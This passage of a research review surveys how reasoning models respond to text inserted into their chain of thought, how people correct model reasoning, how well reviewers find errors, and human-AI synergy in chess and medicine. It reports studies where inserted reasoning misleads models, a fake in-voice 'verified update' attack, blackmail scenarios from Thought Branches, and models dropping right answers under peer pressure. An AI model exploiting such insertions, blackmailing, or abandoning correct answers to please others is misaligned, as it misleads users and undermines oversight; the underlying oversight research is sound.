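Li and Goyal tested recoverability and guidability, both defined in the opening section, on the same range of model sizes. For recoverability, they kept between 0% and 80% of a model's reasoning on a problem, added "Wait. Let me think", and pasted in the first fifth of the same model's reasoning on a different problem. A model that continues from the pasted reasoning will answer the wrong question.

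On 200 mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved eight times out of eight, average recoverability was 74.9%, compared with 59.1% in coding. A model's strength poorly predicted how well it would recover. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the mathematics tests, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

Training seems to explain part of this. Li and Goyal found that small models trained to imitate correct solutions by AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than those trained to imitate QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, though their test scores were similar. Reinforcement learning then raised the weak models' recoverability by 15.3% to 28.9% and their test scores by 5.4% to 7.6%. Li and Goyal suggest that imitation exposes a model only to successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning lets it make mistakes and rewards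 it for recovering. DeepSeek had made a similar criticism of textbook solutions.

The guidability experiment used problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, and started the model's reasoning with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. Ten of the models failed enough problems to be included. On the mathematics problems that all ten failed, guidability ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%. Even with 80% of the stronger model's reasoning, the best of the ten, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, solved 14.2% of these problems.

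Guidability looks higher on each model's own list of hard problems, where it averaged 26.7%, but 18.6% of the guiding texts on those lists already contained the right answer. When the smallest R1-Distill model saw 80% of the stronger model's reasoning, that text already contained the right answer in 46.2% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 43.0%. It sometimes read a correct solution, rejected it and followed a wrong approach instead.

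The same problem inflates the coding scores, which reached 47.3% on the shared problems. Li and Goyal checked this by ending the reasoning right after the guiding text, so the model had to answer without any reasoning of its own. Seven models, each tested on its own list of hard coding problems, averaged about 47% with further reasoning and 41% without it. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from code or answers that the guide had already supplied. Three models gained roughly 10 to 14 points from continuing, so they built on the guidance to some extent, while three others gained less than one point.

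Li and Goyal ran the same test on problems that each model could already solve every time, and all of them scored at least 98%. This shows that the models' failures were not caused by the guide's unfamiliar writing, although a model could get the same score by ignoring the inserted text. Von Recum and colleagues found a similar limit by switching models partway through. QwQ-32B could finish the smallest model's altered reasoning 97.1% of the time. The smallest model finished QwQ's 67.1% of the time, only about 2 points more than the 65.3% it managed with its own.

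### Why the two experiments disagree

The guidability results do not conflict with the first experiment, which used only problems that the models could solve, but the two experiments' results on distraction do conflict. Both experiments included five of the same models and inserted the opening of unrelated reasoning, so their results in mathematics can be roughly compared.

| Model | Von Recum and colleagues, average of five positions | Li and Goyal, at the very start | Li and Goyal, average of four later positions |
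|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.7% | 44.0% | 64.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.5% | 48.5% | 79.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 96.0% | 65.5% | 85.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97.7% | 21.0% | 82.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 90.9% | 53.0% | 86.4% |

Where the text was inserted accounts for a large part of the gap. Von Recum and colleagues left at least the first tenth or so of the reasoning in place, and models usually begin by restating the question. Li and Goyal sometimes inserted the distraction before the model had written anything. When they repeated that test but kept the model's first paragraph, average recovery rose from 56% to 85%. That paragraph rarely makes progress on the problem, but it seems to give the model something to return to after the distraction.

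The length of the inserted text probably explains much of the remaining difference. Von Recum and colleagues inserted one sentence about the unrelated topic, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of an entire chain of thought. Extra length beyond a fifth mattered less. Doubling the distraction to two-fifths lowered average recovery from about 51% to 47% at the same positions, on a harder mix of problems.

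Who wrote the distraction matters less than one might expect. Li and Goyal repeated their test with text from other models, and for 14 of the 15 models the result changed by less than 5 points. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested insertions in fictional scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and the model's own sentences from other contexts all had little effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences that the model newly generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Inserted text seems to have more influence when it fits the reasoning around it. A long distraction may succeed partly because it creates its own context.

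Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted an entire unhelpful passage at the start of a model's reasoning, the worst position. In one example, the model had to evaluate a polynomial at 8, but the inserted passage evaluated a similar polynomial at 6. Accuracy fell by as much as 92% relative to its original level. The larger models recognised irrelevant passages almost perfectly when asked directly, but still followed them when the passages appeared in their own reasoning. After short irrelevant passages, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

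The failures in that study also show that doubt is a limited safeguard. Yang, Lee and colleagues read 30 failed attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model and found that it had reconsidered at least once in 29 of them, but it was checking its work on the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions and full-length misdirections raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but only to about half the normal level at most.

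### Short instructions in place of solutions

Some researchers insert directions about how to proceed and leave the content to the model. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes short instructions written by an expert or generated by another model. A program can insert them anywhere in the reasoning without retraining the reasoning model. The model's internal attention to these instructions was stronger than to those in an ordinary prompt.

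Yang, Si and colleagues automated the choice of instruction. Where the start of the model's next step is uncertain, their system tries several openings, such as "Next" to move forward or "Putting it together" to summarise, and also lets the model continue unprompted. It scores each resulting step on both how predictable the text is and how much processing it seems to have required inside the network, then keeps the best one. Across six mathematics and science tests, accuracy was comparable or better, and the reasoning was 40.5% to 50.4% as long. On two tests designed to provoke false or misguided answers, such errors fell by 2.5% to 4.1%.

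The simpler version inserted openings in a fixed pattern, which shortened the reasoning on easy problems but lowered accuracy on hard ones. The same instruction can evidently help or hurt depending on when it is inserted. An automatic system can test several instructions at each step and discard the bad ones, but a person typing a single correction has no alternatives to compare it with.

A model that has learned to reject text inserted into its reasoning might also reject a genuine message from the user. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, the researchers inserted updates to the user's request, sometimes alone and sometimes with sentences in the model's own voice stating that it had verified the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. Such sentences may well make the model more cooperative, but anyone able to edit the reasoning could add them to a fake update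 too.

### Tests on larger models

The two main experiments tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. Companies that sell access to larger models often hide the full reasoning and don't let outsiders edit it, which is why Yang, Lee and colleagues could not run their test on OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) instead gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a grade-school problem, with or without an error in it, and asked them to finish the solution.

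In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half. The altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o-mini halved that number and answered 27 instead of the correct 28. The table shows results for errors of this kind on 100 problems.

| Model | Correct working | Working with an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
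| DeepSeek v3.2 | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |

The larger models were much harder to mislead, although GPT-5.2 still lost 7 points on arithmetic it could do easily. Another version left the correct equation in place and added that the problem's author believed something false, for instance that three-quarters of 4,000 is −8,528. GPT-5.2 lost nothing, and the average drop across all models was about 3 points. This is a weak test of deference, because a human guide's mistakes would usually be more plausible and the models might give more weight to a person they were working for.

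These results suggest that larger models are better at handling short errors in easy material, but don't show whether they are also better at handling passages about a different question. Among models of up to 70 billion parameters, Yang, Lee and colleagues found that larger models recovered worse than smaller ones from short passages of this kind, and that both recovered about equally badly from full-length ones. A partial solution in a prompt also differs from text inside the model's own reasoning, because the model can treat it as someone else's work from the start.

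### What a human guide can expect

Inserting a wrong line into a model's reasoning often does little lasting damage, provided that the model can solve the problem and has already restated it. The model takes longer because it has to reject the line, but then it moves on. Inserting a long digression at the very beginning is riskier. Tidying the reasoning so that people can read it is a less obvious risk, because it may delete the hesitations that help the model catch mistakes. That is a problem for the audit argument, but an auditor can manage it by rewriting a separate copy and leaving the working text alone.

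Correct guidance has the opposite problem, because the model may not use it. In the first column of the break-even table, a reviewer repaired 84 wrong steps out of 1,000 and spoiled 32 right ones. If the model used only 9% of the repairs (near the best guidability score on the shared mathematics problems) and undid 75% of the damage (the average recoverability), about 8 repairs and 8 spoiled steps would survive, and the net gain would fall from 52 to about zero. This calculation is pessimistic because the 9% comes from problems that the models almost never solve. Many everyday slips occur in problems well within a model's ability, where a single correction may be enough.

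Neither experiment involved a person who had read the reasoning, found the mistake and explained it. Li and Goyal's guide started from the beginning, regardless of where the model would go wrong. InT targeted the mistake, but the model still rarely solved problems it had always failed. For problems that far beyond a model, a guide who already knows the solution would do better to write it out in full and check that the model has copied it.

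## People correcting a model's written reasoning

Three research teams have built systems that let a person correct a faulty step in a model's reasoning, and all three report more correct answers. But in the largest test, a program with the reference solutions made the corrections instead of a person, so the gains mainly show that models can use good corrections. Whether people can supply such corrections depends partly on how the reasoning is laid out.

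### One faulty solution, corrected three ways

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example from mechanics in *Deep Interaction*. Object A, which weighs 10 newtons, and object B, which weighs 6, hang from a string over frictionless pulleys, and a spring scale measures the tension in the string. The model had to find the scale's reading and the net force on B. It assumed that the objects were at rest. The tension would then have to equal 10 newtons and 6 newtons at once, so the model took the average. It answered 8 newtons for the scale and 2 for the net force.

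In fact the objects accelerate, because A outweighs B by 4 newtons. That force moves both objects, and each object's share is proportional to its mass. B's share is 4 × 6/16 = 1.5 newtons, so the string must pull on B with 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 newtons, and the scale reads 7.5 newtons.

The simplest correction is to object in a follow-up message, such as "The objects aren't at rest, because A is heavier." The model then writes a new solution with the question, its old solution and the objection in its context. Zhou and colleagues say that models often admit the mistake and then repeat it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) lists this as a type of failure, in which the user keeps correcting the model and the output stays much the same.

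A user can also edit the step and let the model continue from there. Here the user replaces the line about objects at rest with "A is heavier, so both accelerate together" and deletes everything after it. This deletion removes the average of 8 newtons, so the model can't copy it. The insertion experiments worked this way, except that a program chose where to cut.

Zhou and colleagues rebuild the prompt instead. The user edits the solution as if in a word processor that tracks changes, and a program turns the result into a new prompt:

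1. It shortens the steps before the edit and hides their numbers, so that the model doesn't repeat old calculations.
2. It puts the user's changes between asterisks for emphasis.
3. It deletes everything after the edit, except for any section headings.
4. A second language model rewrites what remains as a short set of hints.
5. The solver receives the original question and the hints in a new session, and starts again.

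The team added the rewriting because a model that sees nearly the same text tends to continue it in the same way, errors included.

In the mechanics example, the user's edit stated that the objects share one acceleration, that a force of 4 newtons drives them, and that this force divides according to mass. The rewriting left out the 4-newton figure and the rule about mass, and kept part of the false assumption. The model still solved the problem in one attempt. Zhou and colleagues describe the user's edit as free of "additional computational hints". That description is generous, because anyone who could write the edit needed only one more line of arithmetic to get the answer.

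### The Manual Correction System

The earliest of the three systems dates from 2023 and used GPT-3. Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, wanted people to look only at the questions that the model was likely to get wrong. Their Manual Correction System had the model write five solutions to each question and measured how much the answers disagreed:

disagreement = −Σ p log p

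Here p is the share of solutions that gave a particular answer. Five identical answers score 0, and a four-to-one split scores 0.50. People received the 40% of questions with the most disagreement and could change, add or delete a sentence in one of the solutions to each. The model then produced a final answer from the corrected text.

On eight sets of arithmetic problems, human correction raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points over a single uncorrected solution. A majority vote among five answers, without any correction, raised it by 3.3 points, and voting beat human correction on five of the twelve problem sets in the full experiment. Combining the two raised accuracy by 6.4 points, so people added about 3 points to voting alone. Correction helped most with a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, where accuracy rose from 49.2% to 75.4%, and did not help with one about tracking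 coin flips.

People made these corrections, and Cai and colleagues don't mention an answer key when they describe that stage. For many of the problems, people would hardly have needed one. In one, the model had to name the number made of 3 hundreds, 8 tens and 3 ones. It wrote 303, and the corrector changed this to 383. The corrector had already solved the problem, so the experiment shows that GPT-3 could use a corrected step, but it is weaker evidence that correcting the step was better than just answering the question.

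### Vis-CoT

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) displayed the reasoning of Llama-2-70B as a diagram with one box per step. Users could flag a doubtful step, prune a step and everything that followed from it, or add a step of their own for the model to continue from. In one problem, the model had to count the legs on a farm after the farmer sold some cows and bought some chickens. It correctly counted 98 but then added two for the farmer. A user pruned that step in under 15 seconds.

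| Task | Uncorrected reasoning | With Vis-CoT | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.8% | 91.7% | 67% |
| Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 79.5% | 94.1% | 71% |
| Planning trips and events | 68.0% | 92.0% | 75% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the minimum share of wrong answers that the users corrected. If they also spoiled some right answers, they must have corrected more wrong ones to make up for it. These shares are high. The undergraduates in the opening section, who checked similar grade-school problems, found the exact wrong step 66.1% of the time. Even if they had corrected every error they found and spoiled no right answers, they would have fallen just short of the share in the first row.

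The diagram may have made errors easier to see, but the users may also have known the answers. Pather and colleagues don't say whether they did. The team recruited 24 people with a background in computer science or a related field, and only some of them used Vis-CoT. It is unclear how those users covered the test sets. The grade-school test alone has 1,319 problems, which would take about 104 hours at the reported average of 285 seconds each.

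The study also didn't measure how well the same people solve the problems without the model, which would be the most useful comparison. University students would presumably do well at grade-school mathematics, so without that figure it is unclear whether the 91.7% reflects a good partnership or mostly the students' own ability. Users rated their trust in the system at 4.6 out of 5, against 2.8 for ordinary reasoning text, but people can trust a system for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

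### Deep Interaction

Zhou and colleagues tested their rebuilt prompts on a much larger scale, including on 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Correcting that many by hand was impractical, so they wrote a program, QAgent, to take the human's place. A language model inside QAgent compares each attempt with the reference solution and writes feedback on what went wrong. The table shows the share of questions the solver got right in this set and in a set from China's university entrance exam.

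| | 20,000 science questions | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.2% | 68.0% |
| One objection by message | 65.2% | 80.8% |
| One rebuilt prompt | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| Up to four objections | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| Up to four rebuilt prompts | 86.7% | 93.4% |

The team's main claim is a relative improvement of over 25% in correction success. It is based partly on how often a correction fixed the step it targeted. In mathematics, this rate rose from 55.2% with objections to 72.2% with rebuilt prompts, a gain of 17 points, or 31% in relative terms. Other models gained less, with about 12 points for GPT-4o, 13 for Claude 3.7 and under 2 for a small Qwen model. The team also compared its method with an existing one that lets people intervene in the reasoning, and the two were within a point of each other after five rounds, at 96.8% and 96.1%.

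The token saving of about 40% comes largely from starting a new session each time, while the objecting method sent the entire conversation again with every message. A chat program that shortened its history would narrow the gap.

Direct editing may not be the main reason for the better results. Correction success fell by 23.3% when the team removed the program's clean-up of the text, by 17.6% when they removed the rewriting model, and by 10.9% when they gave the solver three rounds of conversation instead of an edited solution.

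QAgent always had the right answer and sometimes revealed it. In one geometry problem, the solver got the signs of both of a point's new coordinates wrong. QAgent's first message mentioned only the vertical coordinate, so the solver fixed only that one. The second message gave the horizontal coordinate as 3/2, and the solver used that value in its answer. The correction took two rounds partly because the first message was incomplete. Revealing answers may help explain why corrections worked so much more often than in Li and Goyal's guidability test, though the problems in that test were also much harder for the models.

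Some evidence suggests that real people can do as well as QAgent. University students brought the solver to the right answer within four rounds on 172 of 200 questions it had failed, compared with 150 for QAgent. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the students could see the reference solutions. In an "expert" version, skilled users could do part of the calculation themselves, which would be expected to help, and 82.4% of the science questions were answered correctly after one correction.

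The rewriting step creates a problem for auditing. In 617 test cases, the rewriting model preserved the user's correction 87.2% of the time. In the other 79, the solver acted on a correction the user had not made. It still fixed the targeted error in 55 of those cases, but a user looking at the edited solution would be mistaken about which correction the solver had received.

### Corrections in ordinary conversations

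These experiments don't show how often people object to a model's reasoning in everyday use. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude chatbot over two weeks in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the Stanford researchers' questions through a tool that uses a language model to label each conversation and releases only totals, so the researchers never saw the conversations.

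Friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong output, occurred in 49.7% of the conversations. Users actively tried to resolve it in 78.7% of these conversations. The labelling model also classified the friction as productive if it led to clarification, better understanding or improved output.

| What the user did | Share judged productive |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
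| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Any direct repair of the problem | 61.8% |

Challenging the reasoning was labelled productive at a higher rate than any other strategy, which is encouraging for the audit argument. But the labelling model could well count an exchange as productive even if the user talked the model out of a right answer, as long as the conversation continued smoothly. People who challenge a model's reasoning may also know more about the subject than people who just rephrase their request, and might have done better with any strategy.

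The labels are uncertain too. Shao and colleagues checked each labelling question on ten public conversations. The model agreed with them 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the instructions until it agreed on all ten. Because they reworded the instructions to fit those ten conversations, the final agreement is weak evidence that the model labelled the other quarter of a million correctly.

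### Whether people can find the faulty step

All of these corrections depend on someone noticing the error. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how the format of the reasoning affects whether people notice errors. They had GPT-5 solve mathematics, logic and factual problems in six formats, kept only the problems where all six answers were right, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, then looked for errors.

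| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step text picked by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

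More people preferred plans than any other format, but plain step-by-step text gave the best results on both measures. When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, participants most often chose the series of smaller questions, the format in which they raised the most false alarms. A company that chose a format by asking users could therefore make them worse reviewers.

These percentages come from small samples. They are consistent with about 26 judgements of correct solutions per format, in which case plans led to 5 false alarms and plain text to 2. The gap in finding errors, roughly 12 out of 21 against 21 out of 22, is harder to attribute to chance. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, so anyone who worked out the right answer from one format could use it to check the others.

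These rates fit into the break-even model from the opening section, except that p is now the share of correct answers, because participants judged whole solutions. This share is lower than the share of correct steps. As before, we assume that reviewers repair 70% of the errors they find and spoil half of the correct answers they wrongly flag. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers from a model that gets 900 right.

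| | Plain step-by-step text | A plan, then its execution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers repaired | 67 | 40 |
| Right answers spoiled | 35 | 86 |
| Net change in right answers | +32 | −46 |
| Break-even point | 0.95 | 0.81 |

With these figures, the same people would improve the model's answers in one layout and damage them in the other. Most of the difference comes from the false-alarm rate, which is the least reliable estimate in this small sample. If people found errors in plans at the same 57.1% rate but raised false alarms only 7.7% of the time, the break-even point would rise from 0.81 to 0.91.

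### When a model gives up a right answer

A false alarm does harm only if the model's answer changes. Someone who edits the text can force a change, but someone who sends a message relies on the model to keep a correct answer and change a wrong one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both. A model answered a multiple-choice question, read the answers of six simulated colleagues, and then answered again. The study used 2,500 questions and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

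In the comparison groups, three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each chose a wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers after seeing such a group, and 62.9% when all six colleagues agreed on the same wrong answer. Unanimity had a smaller effect when the colleagues were right, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that part of this imbalance comes from the questions. A model can abandon a right answer only on a question it got right, and those tend to be easier than the ones it got wrong. The simulated colleagues also gave no reasons. A bare "I go with (B)" may be enough to create doubt, but it doesn't explain how to solve the problem. A user who objects to a specific step gives the model more useful information.

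When the rest of the group agreed on a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%. But Gemma also corrected only 5.0% of its wrong answers when everyone else had the right one. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the share of right answers lost to a unanimous wrong group from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made them less likely to accept a valid correction. Asking them to reflect before finalising the answer also reduced both kinds of change.

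If the break-even model uses the repair and damage rates for unanimous groups (51.5% and 62.9%) instead of its assumed rates, break-even falls from 0.95 to 0.91 for plain text and from 0.81 to 0.71 for plans. This substitution is rough because the rates come from groups of six simulated colleagues rather than one human user, and today's leading models may behave quite differently from these small ones.

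In one example in *Deep Interaction*, a larger model, Qwen-VL-Max, had to compare two power sources using a graph of voltage against current. It correctly stated that a steeper line means a higher internal resistance, but misread which line was steeper. QAgent, the only objector, replied that a steeper line means a lower resistance, which is false. The model adopted the false rule, kept its misreading, and chose the right option only because the two errors cancelled out. Zhou and colleagues warn that their own method carries a similar risk, because a model that follows edits closely may also follow wrong ones and invent a justification for them.

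### Whether reviewers keep their skill

The rates in these studies describe people at one moment. People who let a system do their reasoning for long enough may get worse at reviewing it because they lose practice. How much practice they get depends on the system's design. Editing a faulty step requires a user to work out the right one, which typing "that looks wrong, try again" does not. An agent that works for hours and returns only a finished result gives its user no steps to check.

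If this happens, it will matter more as models improve. Suppose that long reliance halved a reviewer's chance of noticing an error, from the opening section's 60% to 30%, and changed nothing else. The break-even accuracy would fall from 0.91 to 0.84. The model's own accuracy would probably be rising at the same time, and together the two changes could turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one.

There is little direct evidence. Shao and colleagues warn of gradual deskilling, and one of their results is consistent with it. People reworked the model's output more as tasks became more serious, but only up to a point. They did so in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks and 52% of those about the most serious tasks, such as legal filings. Requests for explanation rose from 11% to 21% between the same two categories. Shao and colleagues read this as a possible weakening of oversight where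 it matters most, but it could equally mean that people sensibly try to understand a legal document before they change it.

Other figures in the same study suggest that most people weren't using the chatbot passively. They used the output without changes in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those about the most serious. When users were trying to learn something, the chatbot actively taught them in 67% of conversations, but nobody tested what they learned. The study also excluded Anthropic's agent products, where people see less of the work and the risk to their skills is probably greater. Two weeks of conversations can't reveal a slow decline in skill. Detecting one would require testing the same people on finding errors before and after months of use.

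## People overruling a stronger system in chess, medicine and storm forecasting

Chess players, doctors and weather forecasters have worked with strong machines for years, and their results are well recorded. The evidence is indirect, because people in these fields replace a system's conclusion and leave its reasoning alone. Overruling is also harder for the system to correct than editing, since a language model often rejects a wrong line inserted into its reasoning, but a chess engine can't take back a move its operator has already played. Still, in these fields, human input on average stops helping once the machine outperforms people, and it often does harm. The main exceptions are cases where people have information that the machine lacks.

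### Helping the person or beating the machine

People can mean two things when they say that a human and a machine work well together. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, define them using P(H), the person's score alone, P(A), the machine's score alone, and P(H + A), the score of the two together:

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

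Suppose a player finds the best move in 60% of positions, an engine finds it in 90%, and together they find it in 85%. Augmentation is +25 points because the pair does better than the player alone, so the player has good reason to like the engine. Synergy is −5 points because the pair does worse than the engine alone.

Measuring synergy requires scores for the person alone, the system alone, and the two together. The Vis-CoT study in the previous section did not test its users without the model, so it could not measure synergy. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 chess studies, and only seven of them evaluated it.

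### Chess played by people and engines together

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult an engine, a program that analyses positions and suggests moves. The engine would calculate and catch blunders while the person planned. Later "freestyle" events allowed any combination of people and programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, human-engine teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines. Amateurs won the first of these tournaments. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a "weak human plus machine plus better process" could beat a strong computer alone.

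The lead was narrower than that suggests. According to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, the winning team ran Hydra, a program with its own multiprocessor hardware. Vasik Rajlich came second with his engine Rybka, which also came third playing without human help.

In a broader comparison, the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Ken Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing Stockfish's preferred move, but did slightly worse than the engines on average error size. The error measure probably deserves more weight, because the two Go networks showed that agreement with an expert can be a poor guide to playing strength. However, the engine matches with the smallest average errors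 also allowed more thinking time.

No single result marks the end of the centaurs' advantage. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes an event in which 30 entrants could use any software and hardware. Anson Williams, a veteran of centaur chess, led after 18 of 29 rounds. In a similar event in 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur third. These are single tournaments, and the entrants' computers were not equally powerful. The essayist Gwern, quoted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), put the centaur era at "barely a decade" in chess and at most a year in Go. This is an informed opinion that roughly fits the tournament dates.

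In teams of people and chess programs, the person often had to choose between programs that disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that engines eventually became too strong for this to make sense. Choosing between engines later became useful again because the best ones now work on quite different principles, but a program makes the choice.

### What happened to chess skill

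Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, followed 112 players through three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. In conventional chess, the players had no engine. In centaur chess they could consult one, and in engine chess they only selected, tuned and supervised the engine.

| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
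| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each side's turns | 80 | 100 | 140 |

In conventional games, a player rated 183 points higher than another (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, where players use a chess engine, chess skill had no detectable effect on the chance of winning, though the same difference in rating reduced the risk of losing by about 2 percentage points. Players with an engine made far fewer serious mistakes but also fewer exceptionally good moves.

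So the engines had replaced the skill that used to decide games, but Krakowski and colleagues found that some players were still consistently better than others at working with engines. This ability was unrelated to chess skill, or even negatively related to it. One possible reason is that strong players trust their own judgement too much, though the tournament results can't confirm this. The study also compared players only with each other, not with the same engine playing alone.

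### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess favours the human side more, because players have days for each move. They may use engines, but the rules require them to decide their own moves. In each of the four world championship finals below, 17 players played 16 games each.

| Final | Years | Wins by the champion |
|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 2 |
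| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 1 each, for ten joint champions |

The first two rows come from results published by the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. In the 32nd final, 119 of the 136 games were draws, according to a press summary on Slashdot. A commenter in the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* points out that the champion, Jon Edwards, won one game because his opponent entered the wrong move and another because his opponent withdrew. For the 33rd final, Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten resulting from one player's death.

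Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, argues that when an engine rates several moves as nearly equal, a person would be "daft" to take the top one automatically. He would rather follow a plan learned from grandmaster games with the same structure. In one game of the final, he spent 38 moves manoeuvring his opponent into advancing a pawn by one square, though the game still ended in a draw. He says no computer would have found the sequence, and a commenter in the online discussion agrees that it was too far ahead for an engine to find.

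Draws make it hard to tell whether such plans have any value. If both sides have an engine that defends almost perfectly, a real human contribution may never change a result. A better test, proposed in the discussion, is to match Edwards and his equipment against an unmodified engine operated by a novice. The championship can't provide that comparison because every entrant is a person making decisions.

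It is also uncertain whether human input now does harm in chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi's conclusion matches that of the break-even model, and they call a person who can overrule a far stronger machine an "asymmetric error channel". Edwards's opponent provided a small real example by entering the wrong move, which an engine connected directly to the board would not have done. But the number of draws suggests that the finalists rarely overrule their engines badly, possibly because they mostly agree with them.

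*Modeling the Centaur* provides some evidence that a weaker partner can, in principle, help a stronger one. It simulated teams of Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, a much stronger engine that learned through self-play. Another network learned which partner to trust in each position, and it chose better than a chess expert did. The ring attacks on KataGo also suggest that a weaker partner can help, provided that somebody can tell when that partner is right. In the simulation, however, both partners were programs, and a program decided which one to trust.

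### An average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They calculated 370 effects for synergy, the difference between the combination's performance and that of people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The average was −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of that size means the combination scored 2.3 points lower. On average, combinations still did better than people working alone.

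People and an AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, highlights an experiment on spotting fake reviews, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time and giving people the final decision made the results worse. A plausible explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI's answer. Combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions, according to MIT Sloan.

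The break-even model predicts this pattern, which comes from far more data than any single study of edited reasoning. The average may be somewhat too low, because the benchmark is whichever side scored higher in the experiment, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. That can push measured synergy slightly below zero even when the true value is zero. This bias would not easily explain why the effect was positive when people were stronger.

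The experiments are also old for AI research, since the search covered studies published from January 2020 to June 2023. Ciancarini and Pareschi still relied on the meta-analysis in September 2026. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so they are probably now stronger than people at more tasks. If the pattern has held, human input now lowers performance on more tasks too.

### Doctors working with AI

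In a large medical study, by contrast, groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than medical professionals alone or AI systems alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the study, which covered over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. The researchers attribute the result to people and machines making different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancel out.

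A group can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. In an invented example, three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time, and the majority decides. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, of cases. Adding an AI to a group of doctors can therefore help even if it is no better than they are, and adding a doctor to a group of AIs can help even if the doctor is somewhat worse.

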